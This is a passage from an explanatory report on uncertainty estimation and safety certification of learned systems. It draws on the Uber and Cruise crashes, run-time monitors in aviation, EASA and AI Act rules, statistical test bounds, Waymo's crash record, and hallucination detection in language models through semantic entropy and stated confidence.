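Instead, the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The human operator was supposed to take over in such an emergency, but the software gave no alert until the second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe.

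The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the danger. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

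Chow's rule gives a different threshold for each action. Braking hard on a false alarm can cause a crash behind the car. Easing off the accelerator four seconds earlier does almost no harm if the alarm is false, so a much smaller probability of danger is enough to justify it.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is Uber's own estimate, and because the company had made many changes at once, the estimate doesn't show how much the tracking fix contributed.

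### When stopping is not the end of the danger

When a model is uncertain, the usual fallback is to ask a person. An eye clinic can wait two days for a specialist, but the Uber operator had only a fifth of a second after the alert. According to *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, when decisions must be made in milliseconds, the only options are automatic ones that stop operations in a reasonable way. It can be hard to work out what a reasonable way to stop is.

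On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The car was carrying out a safety manoeuvre to reach what developers of automated vehicles call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the definition requires only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk, as the name suggests. According to Cruise, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed,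 because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. They saw the collision on a slightly delayed video. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. That seems right on almost any estimate of the harms. If blocking a lane for a minute counts as 1 unit of harm and dragging a person counts as 100,000, the car should wait unless the probability that someone is under it is below 1 in 100,000. A probability that low would not have been justified just after the car hit what its software presumed might be a person.

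Waiting also causes problems. Stranded Cruise robotaxis had blocked streets in San Francisco and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suspects that the resulting criticism encouraged designers to get cars out of the road quickly, though the investigators' reports don't establish this.

Cruise and Koopman also disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Cruise writes that the car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Koopman cites the technical report that Cruise commissioned, which found that braking as soon as she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact. Earlier, the car had sped up while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but acting on it left the car less time to react to what followed.

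One fallback worked when the pedestrian's body caused a front wheel to spin. The software detected that the car was not moving as it should and brought it to a gradual stop. Without this check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The software stopped the car without ever recognising that anyone was trapped, although the car's side camera had her legs in view the whole time.

### Monitors and fallbacks

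Many engineers want to build systems around checks like this one. In these systems, a complex component, such as a neural network, controls a machine while a simpler runtime monitor supervises it. If the monitor detects a problem, it switches control to a simple recovery function that engineers can verify thoroughly. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) describes this design for aircraft and calls it run-time assurance. The usual alternative, design-time assurance, means showing before the aircraft flies that each part will meet its safety objectives.

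Cima and colleagues describe an experimental system that taxis an aircraft along a runway, using a neural network to find the centre line. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, if the network's output conflicts with that of a conventional vision program, or if a detector flags the camera image as unlike the training data. The designers did not trust the detector enough to rely on it for safety.

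This approach is attractive because nobody has to prove the network safe. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a presentation by the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, makes the strongest version of this claim, that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly but the architecture ensures that this doesn't affect safety.

In work completed in 2021, EASA and Daedalean accepted that the design can be valid where it is possible, but raised four objections to it as a general solution. They were criticising the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard, which EASA did not accept as a way to comply with its rules.

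1. There may be no simple safe state. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but standing still on a runway may not be the safest thing to do.
2. The monitor may have to be as complex as the component it watches. To check whether a network has missed another aircraft, a monitor has to look for aircraft too.
3. The combination may behave in unexpected ways, especially when control switches from one part to another.
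4. Even a perfect monitor guarantees only that someone or something notices the failures. The network may still fail often.

A rough calculation shows how much the first objection can matter. Suppose a network makes 1,000 dangerous errors in a million hours of operation, each of which would cause an accident without intervention. The monitor misses 1 of these errors and also raises 10,000 false alarms. The fallback ends in an accident 1% of the time, whether the alarm is real or false.

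| Source of accidents | Fallback fails 1% of the time | Fallback fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the monitor misses | 1 | 1 |
| Real alarms, failed fallback | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms, failed fallback | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 111 | 12 |

The monitor cuts accidents from 1,000 to 111, but a monitor that missed nothing would prevent only one more accident. To prevent many more, engineers have to reduce false alarms or make the fallback safer. The calculation assumes that the monitor rarely fails on the same inputs as the network, which is often doubtful.

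Defenders of the design can answer part of this objection. ASTM says engineers may use run-time assurance alongside design-time assurance, not only in place of it. The standard's scope, reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also requires monitors and other components to meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. An engineer therefore can't add a low-quality monitor to an untested network and call the result safe. But these requirements don't create a safe state where none exists or make it easier to build a monitor that recognises other aircraft.

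Cima and colleagues prefer to put the effort into the network itself. They would limit it to the smallest possible task, such as finding aircraft in single images, and leave tracking to conventional software. They would still use a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but the network, tracker and detector would together have to meet a high standard, which could not be lowered by adding an outside monitor. Daedalean sells learned software for aircraft, so it has a commercial interest in regulators accepting evidence about the network.

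The better approach probably depends on the task. For taxiing, braking is usually safe and satellite navigation provides an independent check, so a monitor can help a lot. Spotting other aircraft in flight has no equally simple fallback. A detector that switches off in poor light may never give a wrong answer, but the pilot still has to find the other aircraft.

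## Can uncertainty estimates help to certify a critical system?

If an aircraft's traffic detector switches off in poor light, the pilot can still look out of the window. But before anyone installs the detector, a regulator has to decide how often it may fail and what evidence would show that it stays within that limit.

Developers usually present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from one broad claim, for example that an eye-scan service sends home at most 1 in 5,000 patients with an undetected blinding disease. The developers then split the claim into smaller ones that evidence can support:

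- Inside its operational design domain (ODD), the model misses a blinding disease in at most 1 of 1,000 patients.
- The uncertainty estimate sends at least 80% of those patients to a specialist.
- The specialist recognises the disease.
- The clinic stays inside the ODD and notices if it leaves.

If all four hold, at most 20% of the model's errors go undetected, which lowers the rate from 1 in 1,000 patients to 1 in 5,000. Without the uncertainty estimate, the model would have to make one-fifth as many errors to reach that rate. But the 80% is a share of the patients the model gets wrong, so the developers need a good number of its mistakes to test the estimate on.

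### How much a warning is worth

Aviation engineers grade failures by their consequences, and the grade often depends on whether anyone knows about the failure. Cima and colleagues graded the failures of a camera system for detecting other aircraft.

| What happens | System advises a pilot | System flies the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| It stops working and reports this, with no other aircraft near | Minor | Minor |
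| It stops working and reports this, with another aircraft near | Minor | Hazardous |
| It stops working unnoticed, with no other aircraft near | Major | Hazardous |
| It stops working unnoticed, with another aircraft near | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

For large airliners, engineers usually allow a hazardous failure once in 10 million flight hours and a catastrophic one once in a billion. If a warning makes a catastrophic failure only hazardous, it is allowed to happen 100 times as often. Failures that occur without a warning must still meet the stricter limit, so if an autonomous system loses sight of nearby traffic once in 10 million hours, its warnings must catch 99% of those failures.

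The best argument for using uncertainty estimation in certification is probably that it can change what happens when the network fails, although it doesn't make failures less frequent.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

Developers of airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C. They trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement, so a reviewer can check why any line is there.

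Nobody can answer that question for one of a network's millions of weights. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the equivalent of source code is the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) traces the problem to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

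*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also argues, less convincingly, that neural networks break DO-178C's assumption that software is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A trained network normally does give the same output for the same image. The difficulty is that nobody can work out from the requirements what it will do with an image it has not seen.

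*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats aviation as proof that complex systems can have verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds, which it finds missing from AI regulation. This slightly overstates what aviation has achieved, because the numerical limits apply to failures of aircraft systems. The software standard, DO-178C, sets how rigorously developers must work but doesn't require them to measure how often the software fails. Developers can't trace the weights of a learned component to requirements, but they can measure its error rates, so most of the evidence has to be statistical.

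EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, is preparing ED-324, a standard for learned components, with a target date of December 2026.

### What the rules ask for

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Written in response to the EU's AI Act, it sets out a general framework of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal will connect this framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards AI requirements.

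EASA's concept papers, which are guidance and not law, show its technical thinking more clearly. Issue 02, from 2024, applies to machine learning that assists people or works with them, and lists the "particular sources of uncertainties" in machine learning among the main challenges. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with a person at a distance or with nobody present. The table of failures suggests that removing the pilot can raise the severity of the same fault from hazardous to catastrophic.

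In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out questions that a regulator might put to a developer. Several bear on uncertainty:

- What are the boundaries of the operational domain, and what should the system not be used for?
- Does the evidence cover abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal ones?
- How will the operator detect drift in the data or a decline in performance after deployment?
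- Is the role expected of the human realistic?

The effort should match the risk. EASA accepts that a software tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

The demand about operating conditions is hard to meet. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA asks in its guidance for evidence that the operational design domain (ODD) contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into boxes and checking the data in each. Ten conditions, such as altitude, brightness and distance, with five ranges each, give 5¹⁰ boxes, or almost 10 million. Many combinations will never occur in flight, but somebody has to show which ones. A single image in a box is also very weak evidence about the rest of that box.

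Article 15 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems in general. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness. The article doesn't mention uncertainty estimates or set numerical requirements, so a developer could comply without reporting how uncertain individual predictions are.

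Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations start in stages. EU lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Some other new rules apply from 2 December 2026, according to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026). Aircraft come under the Act indirectly, through EASA's rules.

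Two international standards are the most relevant for cars. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but handles a situation badly. Manufacturers have to show that the remaining risk meets criteria for the whole vehicle, and to evaluate how the system responds to "triggering conditions", such as heavy rain, that can start a dangerous reaction. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. If an AI component meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs, its developers must identify this and report it to the people building the larger system.

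### Turning a demand into a test

Rules and customer demands tend to be stated in general terms. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a medical model that should not segment a CT scan, that is, mark which pixels belong to a tumour or an organ, unless it is 99.5% certain. They propose translating each such demand into acceptance criteria with three parts: a specification of the relevant data, a measure of quality, and a threshold.

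The demand leaves open what the model should be certain about. If it means each pixel, a 512 × 512 image with 99.5% of its pixels correct still has about 1,300 wrong ones, and they could all lie in the tumour. A surgeon cares about the whole outline. So let an outline count as acceptable if two specialists would operate on the basis of it, and let "certain" mean a 99.5% chance that the outline is acceptable. One possible set of criteria would then be:

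| Data | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scans inside the model's ODD that it answers | Share with an unacceptable outline | At most 0.5%, with 95% confidence |
| Answered scans with confidence just above 99.5% | Share with an unacceptable outline | At most 0.5%, with 95% confidence |
| All scans inside the ODD | Answered share | At least 70% |
| Scans outside the ODD: other scanners, children, metal implants | Share that the model answers with an unacceptable outline | At most 0.5%, with 95% confidence |

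The first row needs at least 598 answered scans with no unacceptable outlines, because 0.995⁵⁹⁸ is just under 5%. One unacceptable outline raises the number to about 950.

The second row is there because a good average in the first can hide a high error rate among the least confident answers. Chow's rule applies to each scan separately for the same reason. The third row rules out a model that never answers, which would meet the other criteria. Sicking and colleagues warn that developers can "hack" acceptance criteria in this way and suggest having several experts write the criteria independently.

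The choice of measure also matters. The expected calibration error treats overconfidence and underconfidence about equally, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous in a hospital. For numerical predictions, Sicking and colleagues point out that the negative log-likelihood, a loss based on the probability the model assigns to the true value, penalizes understating uncertainty much more than overstating it. But this loss depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty estimate, which makes a threshold hard to justify.

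Setting thresholds is the least scientific part of certification. A hospital can say how many botched operations it would tolerate, but it needs assumptions about surgeons, second opinions and follow-up scans to turn that number into a threshold of 0.5%. Sicking and colleagues consider this step inevitably qualitative.

### Why the estimator needs a wider domain than the model

The fourth row tests scans that the model was never meant to handle. This is a fair test because an estimator is most useful at the edge of the model's ODD and beyond it. If the estimate were reliable only inside the ODD, the hospital would first have to know that a scan was inside, which is part of what it wanted to learn from the estimate.

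Sicking and colleagues therefore give the estimator its own ODD, usually larger than the model's. For the CT model, the smaller domain might be adults scanned on two named machines, and the larger one any CT scan of a human abdomen. Outside the smaller domain but inside the larger one, the model can be wrong often, as long as the estimated uncertainty is high enough for the wrong answers to be withheld. They suggest defining the outer boundary both by setting limits on describable features and by collecting examples that are clearly inside, clearly outside or on the borderline. If the limits and the examples disagree, the description of the domain needs to be revised.

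The larger domain must also have a boundary. Checks that involve no learning, such as reading the scanner type from the file, can reject many inputs outside it.

### Conditions for a network in the cockpit

Cima and colleagues treat a neural network as an imperfect sensor. Tests and statistical theory can give a bound of the form

average error in operation < average error measured in development + ε

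where ε shrinks as the amount of data grows. A safety case needs more than this average, and their analysis sets three further conditions.

Engineers must know the covariances of the errors, meaning how large the errors are and how they vary together, because a tracker that treats correlated errors as independent will be overconfident. Developers should correct systematic errors through the training data. If they can't, they should find out where the errors occur and deal with those conditions separately.

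The network must also have no hidden weak regions. Suppose it misses 8% of aircraft seen against snow but only 0.02% of other aircraft, and that 1% of aircraft appear against snow. The overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.02% + 0.01 × 8%, or about 0.1%, which looks excellent despite the high miss rate against snow. Uncertainty estimates can help find such regions by showing where confidence is low, but they won't reveal a region where the network is confident and wrong.

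The remaining condition is a bound on how often an unfamiliar input gets past the out-of-distribution detector. The guarantee on average error does not apply to such inputs, so a cautious engineer counts each of them as a failure:

failure rate ≤ failure rate on familiar inputs + share of unfamiliar inputs × share the detector misses

If a network fails on 1 in a million familiar images, 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector misses 5% of the unfamiliar ones, the total failure rate is 6 in a million, with 1 from familiar images and 5 from the detector's misses. Improving the network would therefore hardly help. The detector's 5% miss rate is also the hardest of the three figures to establish, because it depends on which unfamiliar images the developers thought of.

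Cima and colleagues also want developers to check calibration carefully wherever a tracker uses the network's confidence scores. All these conditions seem reasonable, but stating them doesn't show that anyone can collect the required evidence for a system as critical as one on an aircraft.

### A LiDAR test of the whole idea

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026), Patel and Jung tried to collect this kind of evidence for cars. They used ensembles of four networks to detect cars with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and to draw a three-dimensional box around each one. One uncertainty score rose when the networks' boxes differed in position and size, and another rose when the networks' confidence that a car was there fell. Boxes with an uncertainty score above a threshold never reached the software that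 plans the car's path.

The performance target limited the share of wrong boxes among those accepted, averaged over frames (single LiDAR images). Patel and Jung selected thresholds with a statistical method that guarantees the limit with 95% probability, but only for data like those used in the selection. They then kept each threshold and changed the conditions, switching in both directions between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the public datasets KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. The target could be met, not met or undetermined.

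Patel and Jung found several failures when they treated every frame as independent evidence. At a limit of 1%, a threshold chosen on nuScenes clearly failed on KITTI, and some changes of distance caused failures on some random splits of the data. In rain, thresholds failed only at looser limits. Where a threshold did stay within the 1% limit after a change, it kept at most 29% of the correct boxes. Discarding most of the cars the software had correctly found would be unsafe, so Patel and Jung recommend a second target for missed objects.

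The rain result shows a weakness of AUROC, which researchers usually use to judge uncertainty estimates. For the score based on confidence, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 in clear weather to 0.856 in rain, so the score ranked right and wrong boxes no worse. Yet with a threshold chosen for a 10% limit, the average share of wrong boxes rose from 9% to 17%. More of the boxes were wrong in rain, and they were spread differently over the frames. AUROC is not sensitive to either change.

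All these findings assume that frames are independent, but frames from the same recording are not. A nuScenes recording lasts about 20 seconds, with labelled frames half a second apart, so neighbouring frames show the same cars from almost the same place. When Patel and Jung counted each recording as one piece of evidence, only 5 of 240 comparisons were conclusive, all at the loose 10% limit. For each condition, a 1% limit requires at least 299 recordings to select a threshold and 368 more to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, including 24 of rain in daylight.

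The nuScenes detectors had about half the usual training and found fewer than half of the labelled cars, so the error rates may not carry over to a commercial system. A better detector would not fix the shortage of independent recordings, which would be worse at any limit strict enough for a real car.

### How much testing would be enough?

The numbers in the CT and LiDAR examples come from the same short calculation. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

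(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 flawless trials, a system's failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. To show that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network would, strictly speaking, restart the count.

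Conventional software has the same problem, which is one reason its standards rely on the development process. For learned components, engineers need some other evidence from outside the test, and each kind of evidence depends on an assumption.

A Bayesian engineer can express prior knowledge about the failure rate λ as a distribution, such as T₀ × exp(−T₀λ). After T hours without failure, T₀ + T replaces T₀ in this distribution, and the upper bound becomes 3/(T₀ + T). The prior therefore counts as much as T₀ hours of testing without failure. To reach a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour after only 1 million hours of testing, the engineer must start with a prior equivalent to 2,999 million hours, so the test contributes almost nothing.

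A different prior can make testing look far more powerful. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the failure rate is one per billion hours and otherwise expects one per million. After 3 million hours without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%. It falls this far only because the prior rules out every rate in between. If the engineer had also given a 10% probability to one failure per 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit, the probability of that rate would still be more than 8% after the same test.

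**Testing where failures happen.** If dangerous failures occur only in freezing fog, and fog makes up 1 hour in 1,000, a limit of one dangerous failure per billion hours overall allows one per million hours of fog. The testers then need 3 million hours in fog, or somewhat fewer if they can simulate it. They must also know how common fog is and be right that no dangerous failures occur in clear air.

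**Earlier versions and near misses.** Operating hours from a previous network count as evidence for a new one if the new one fails in the same situations, at the same rate or less. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give results sooner, provided that the ratio of near misses to accidents stays the same. A new network could break both assumptions, for example if it brakes more smoothly in ordinary traffic but fails to detect motorcycles.

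**Splitting the system.** Engineers can test the parts separately and multiply their failure rates, which is much cheaper if the parts fail independently.

### Why a monitor may add little

The monitor-and-fallback design is the obvious way to split a system. If a model fails once in 1,000 cases and a monitor misses 1% of those failures, only 1 case in 100,000 is an undetected failure. Showing this directly would take 300,000 flawless cases. Showing each part separately seems to take only 3,000 flawless cases for the model and 300 failures, all caught, for the monitor.

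The saving is smaller than it appears, because a model that fails once in 1,000 cases needs about 300,000 cases to produce 300 failures. Developers usually avoid collecting that many cases by creating failures artificially, for example by blurring images. They then have to assume that a monitor will catch natural and artificial failures equally well.

There is also a more basic problem. The correct formula is

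P(undetected failure) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the model failed)

The last condition is easily violated. A monitor may miss 1% of problems in general but half of those that cause the model to err, because both were trained on the same images and labels and use the same camera. For example, an aircraft that fades into the clouds is hard for both to detect. If the monitor misses half of the model's errors, 1 case in 2,000 is an undetected error, 50 times as many as if it missed 1%.

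| Share of the model's failures that the monitor misses | Undetected failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

A few shared blind spots can cause this. If the monitor misses all of one 10% subset of the model's failures and 1% of the rest, it misses about 11% overall, and undetected failures are about 11 times as common as the simple multiplication suggests.

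When a network's own uncertainty estimate serves as its monitor, the risk that both fail on the same inputs is particularly high. In the chest X-ray example, the shortcut that produced the wrong diagnosis also produced the high confidence. A monitor that uses satellite navigation to check a camera shares much less with the network, though both could still depend on the same faulty map. For either kind of monitor, the miss rate reported in the safety case should be measured on the model's actual failures. A developer with only 30 failures, all caught, can claim only that the monitor misses at most about 10% of failures.

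### Doubt about the argument itself

"Uncertainty" can mean a model's estimate that one diagnosis has a 3% chance of being wrong, or a safety engineer's doubt about whether the safety case for the whole service is sound. No calculation inside the model can measure the engineer's doubt.

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, examine this doubt by looking at what a safety argument asserts. They consider its context, its evidence and its inferences. For the eye-scan service, each could be wrong in a different way:

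| Part of the argument | Example of an assertion | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The ODD describes the clinic's patients and cameras | The clinic starts to accept children |
| Evidence | The test found the model's true error rate | The specialists who labelled the scans overlooked early disease |
| Inference | A low error rate and good referrals make the service safe | Referred patients wait so long that they lose their sight |

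Uncertainty about a model's predictions can be high when uncertainty about the system's safety is low, and vice versa. A model with 99.9% confidence in everything may have a very weak safety case, while a model that reports high uncertainty on every blurred scan can have a strong one if there is good evidence that a specialist sees those patients in time.

Adding an uncertainty estimator can also increase doubt about the safety argument. It replaces the claim that the model is rarely wrong with several claims, about how often the model is wrong, how often the estimate catches its errors, and what people do next. Each needs evidence, so the estimator helps the argument only if the new claims are easier to support than the old one. They probably are for the eye-scan service, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 is easier to show than 1 in 5,000 and a specialist is available, but they may not be for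 an aircraft without a pilot.

Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument needs qualitative reasoning as well as measurements, and that developers should keep revising it once the system is in use. This is consistent with the calculation above, since no feasible test before the first flight could rule out a rate of one per 10 million hours, but a fleet in service accumulates hours much faster than a test programme.

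### What Waymo's record can show

Waymo has more such experience than almost any other operator of a learned critical system. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops,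 November 2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had issued two recalls and had no fix yet for one of them.

These facts are consistent. Injury crashes are common enough for 270 million miles to give a fairly precise average, and an 82% reduction is too large to be due to chance. The estimate could still be biased, because Waymo did the analysis and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But it is direct evidence about harm, which calibration scores can't provide.

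An average over miles can hide a weak region, just as it can for a network that detects aircraft over snow. If Waymo's cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than humans on 99% of their miles and three times as many as humans on the other 1%, the overall reduction would still be 82%. The freeway incidents would not appear in the figure because they injured nobody. Regulators who waited for injury data would have learned about the construction zones only after someone was hurt.

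The record is also weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. US drivers cause on average a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three per 270 million. With so few deaths expected, even a large difference could be due to chance. The miles also come from many versions of the software, and the record ends four months before California acted.

Outcome data can't show whether uncertainty estimation contributed to the result either. A car might avoid a crash because it slowed down when its estimated uncertainty was high, or because it classified everything correctly. An outsider would need the car's internal estimates from before each incident, including those from the construction closure, to tell which happened.

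## What can uncertainty estimation do for language models and agents?

The eye-scan model chooses among a few fixed answers and gives each one a score. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can phrase the same answer in thousands of ways. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. These probabilities apply to the wording, so none of them is the chance that a claim is true.

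Suppose a model asked for the capital of France would write "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35%, "The capital of France is Paris" 20% and "Lyon" 5%. Its most likely reply has a probability of only 40%, although 95% of its replies name Paris. The entropy is 1.74 bits over the four replies but only 0.29 bits over the two meanings. Length also tends to lower a reply's probability. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a sentence of 20 tokens at 95% each has a probability of 36%, regardless of its meaning.

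### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of words. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement, and their method looks for the kind that changes when the model answers again. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can differ.
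2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

One of their examples is the cancer drug sotorasib, which targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. A model sometimes gave the right answer and sometimes named a different mutation, G12D. Here are four invented sets of ten answers:

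| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All say G12C (right) | 0 bits |
| 6 say G12C, 3 say G12D, 1 says G12V | 1.30 bits |
| All ten differ | 3.32 bits |
| All say G12D (wrong) | 0 bits |

In the second row, the entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30. The last row shows the method's main limit. If a model has learned a common misconception, it repeats the same wrong answer every time, and the entropy is as low as when it consistently gives the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with such errors. Ten samples can also miss a rare alternative. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten samples contains it.

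Grouping answers also requires judgement. The researchers asked when a television service had launched, and some answers gave the full date while others gave only the year. The method put these in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although the answers agreed.

Semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

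### Later tests

Newer results are much less favourable. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on seven question sets and four models. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, so on several sets it was no better than guessing. Depending on the question set, all sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that a model got wrong.

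Part of this failure comes from how the answers were grouped. Each answer was turned into a list of numbers, and answers with similar enough lists were grouped together, without checking whether the answers implied each other. Two financial summaries that differ only in a company's name can have almost identical lists. On the financial summaries, a variant that used the degree of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups scored 0.750, compared with 0.492 for the standard version. The grouping had therefore discarded information contained in the sampled answers.

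Grouping is probably not the whole explanation. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy with groups based on implication, compared with 0.825 for its own method, which combines 31 features. Its developers made this comparison on their own benchmark. By contrast, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs for semantic entropy between 0.752 and 0.884 on trivia questions for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

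Semantic entropy works for some models and questions, but even in those cases, Phillips and colleagues found many wrong answers with an entropy near zero. This matters most for a developer who wants a very low error rate. With one model on biomedical questions, an entropy threshold could bring the error rate among answered questions down to 15% only if the model refused nearly every question.

Token probabilities can help detect repeated errors, because a model may give the same wrong answer ten times while assigning a low probability to the crucial word. Pawar and colleagues averaged this token uncertainty over all the samples. With GPT-5.4, the resulting score had the highest AUROC on three of the seven question sets. However, when all answers fell into one group, between 21% and 56% of the wrong ones had lower token uncertainty than a typical right one. No score based on token uncertainty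 or disagreement between answers can detect an error that the model repeats consistently and with high probability.

### Asking the model, or reading its activations

A method that takes less computation is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, while others asked for a particular word in a famous book or a fact that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

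Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

A model can have a worse Brier score than the guesser's 0.1875 and still be well calibrated. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The guesser scores better because it is wrong 75% of the time, which makes its results slightly easier to predict. This does not explain the worst score, 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because even a model that stated 50% for every answer would score 0.25. Most of Flash-Lite's answers had a stated confidence either near 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident about spatial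 questions and words in books.

The confidence that small language models state in their answers is often useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Researchers can also estimate uncertainty from a model's internal computations. While a model processes a question, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer will be right. It needs questions with known answers for training, and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

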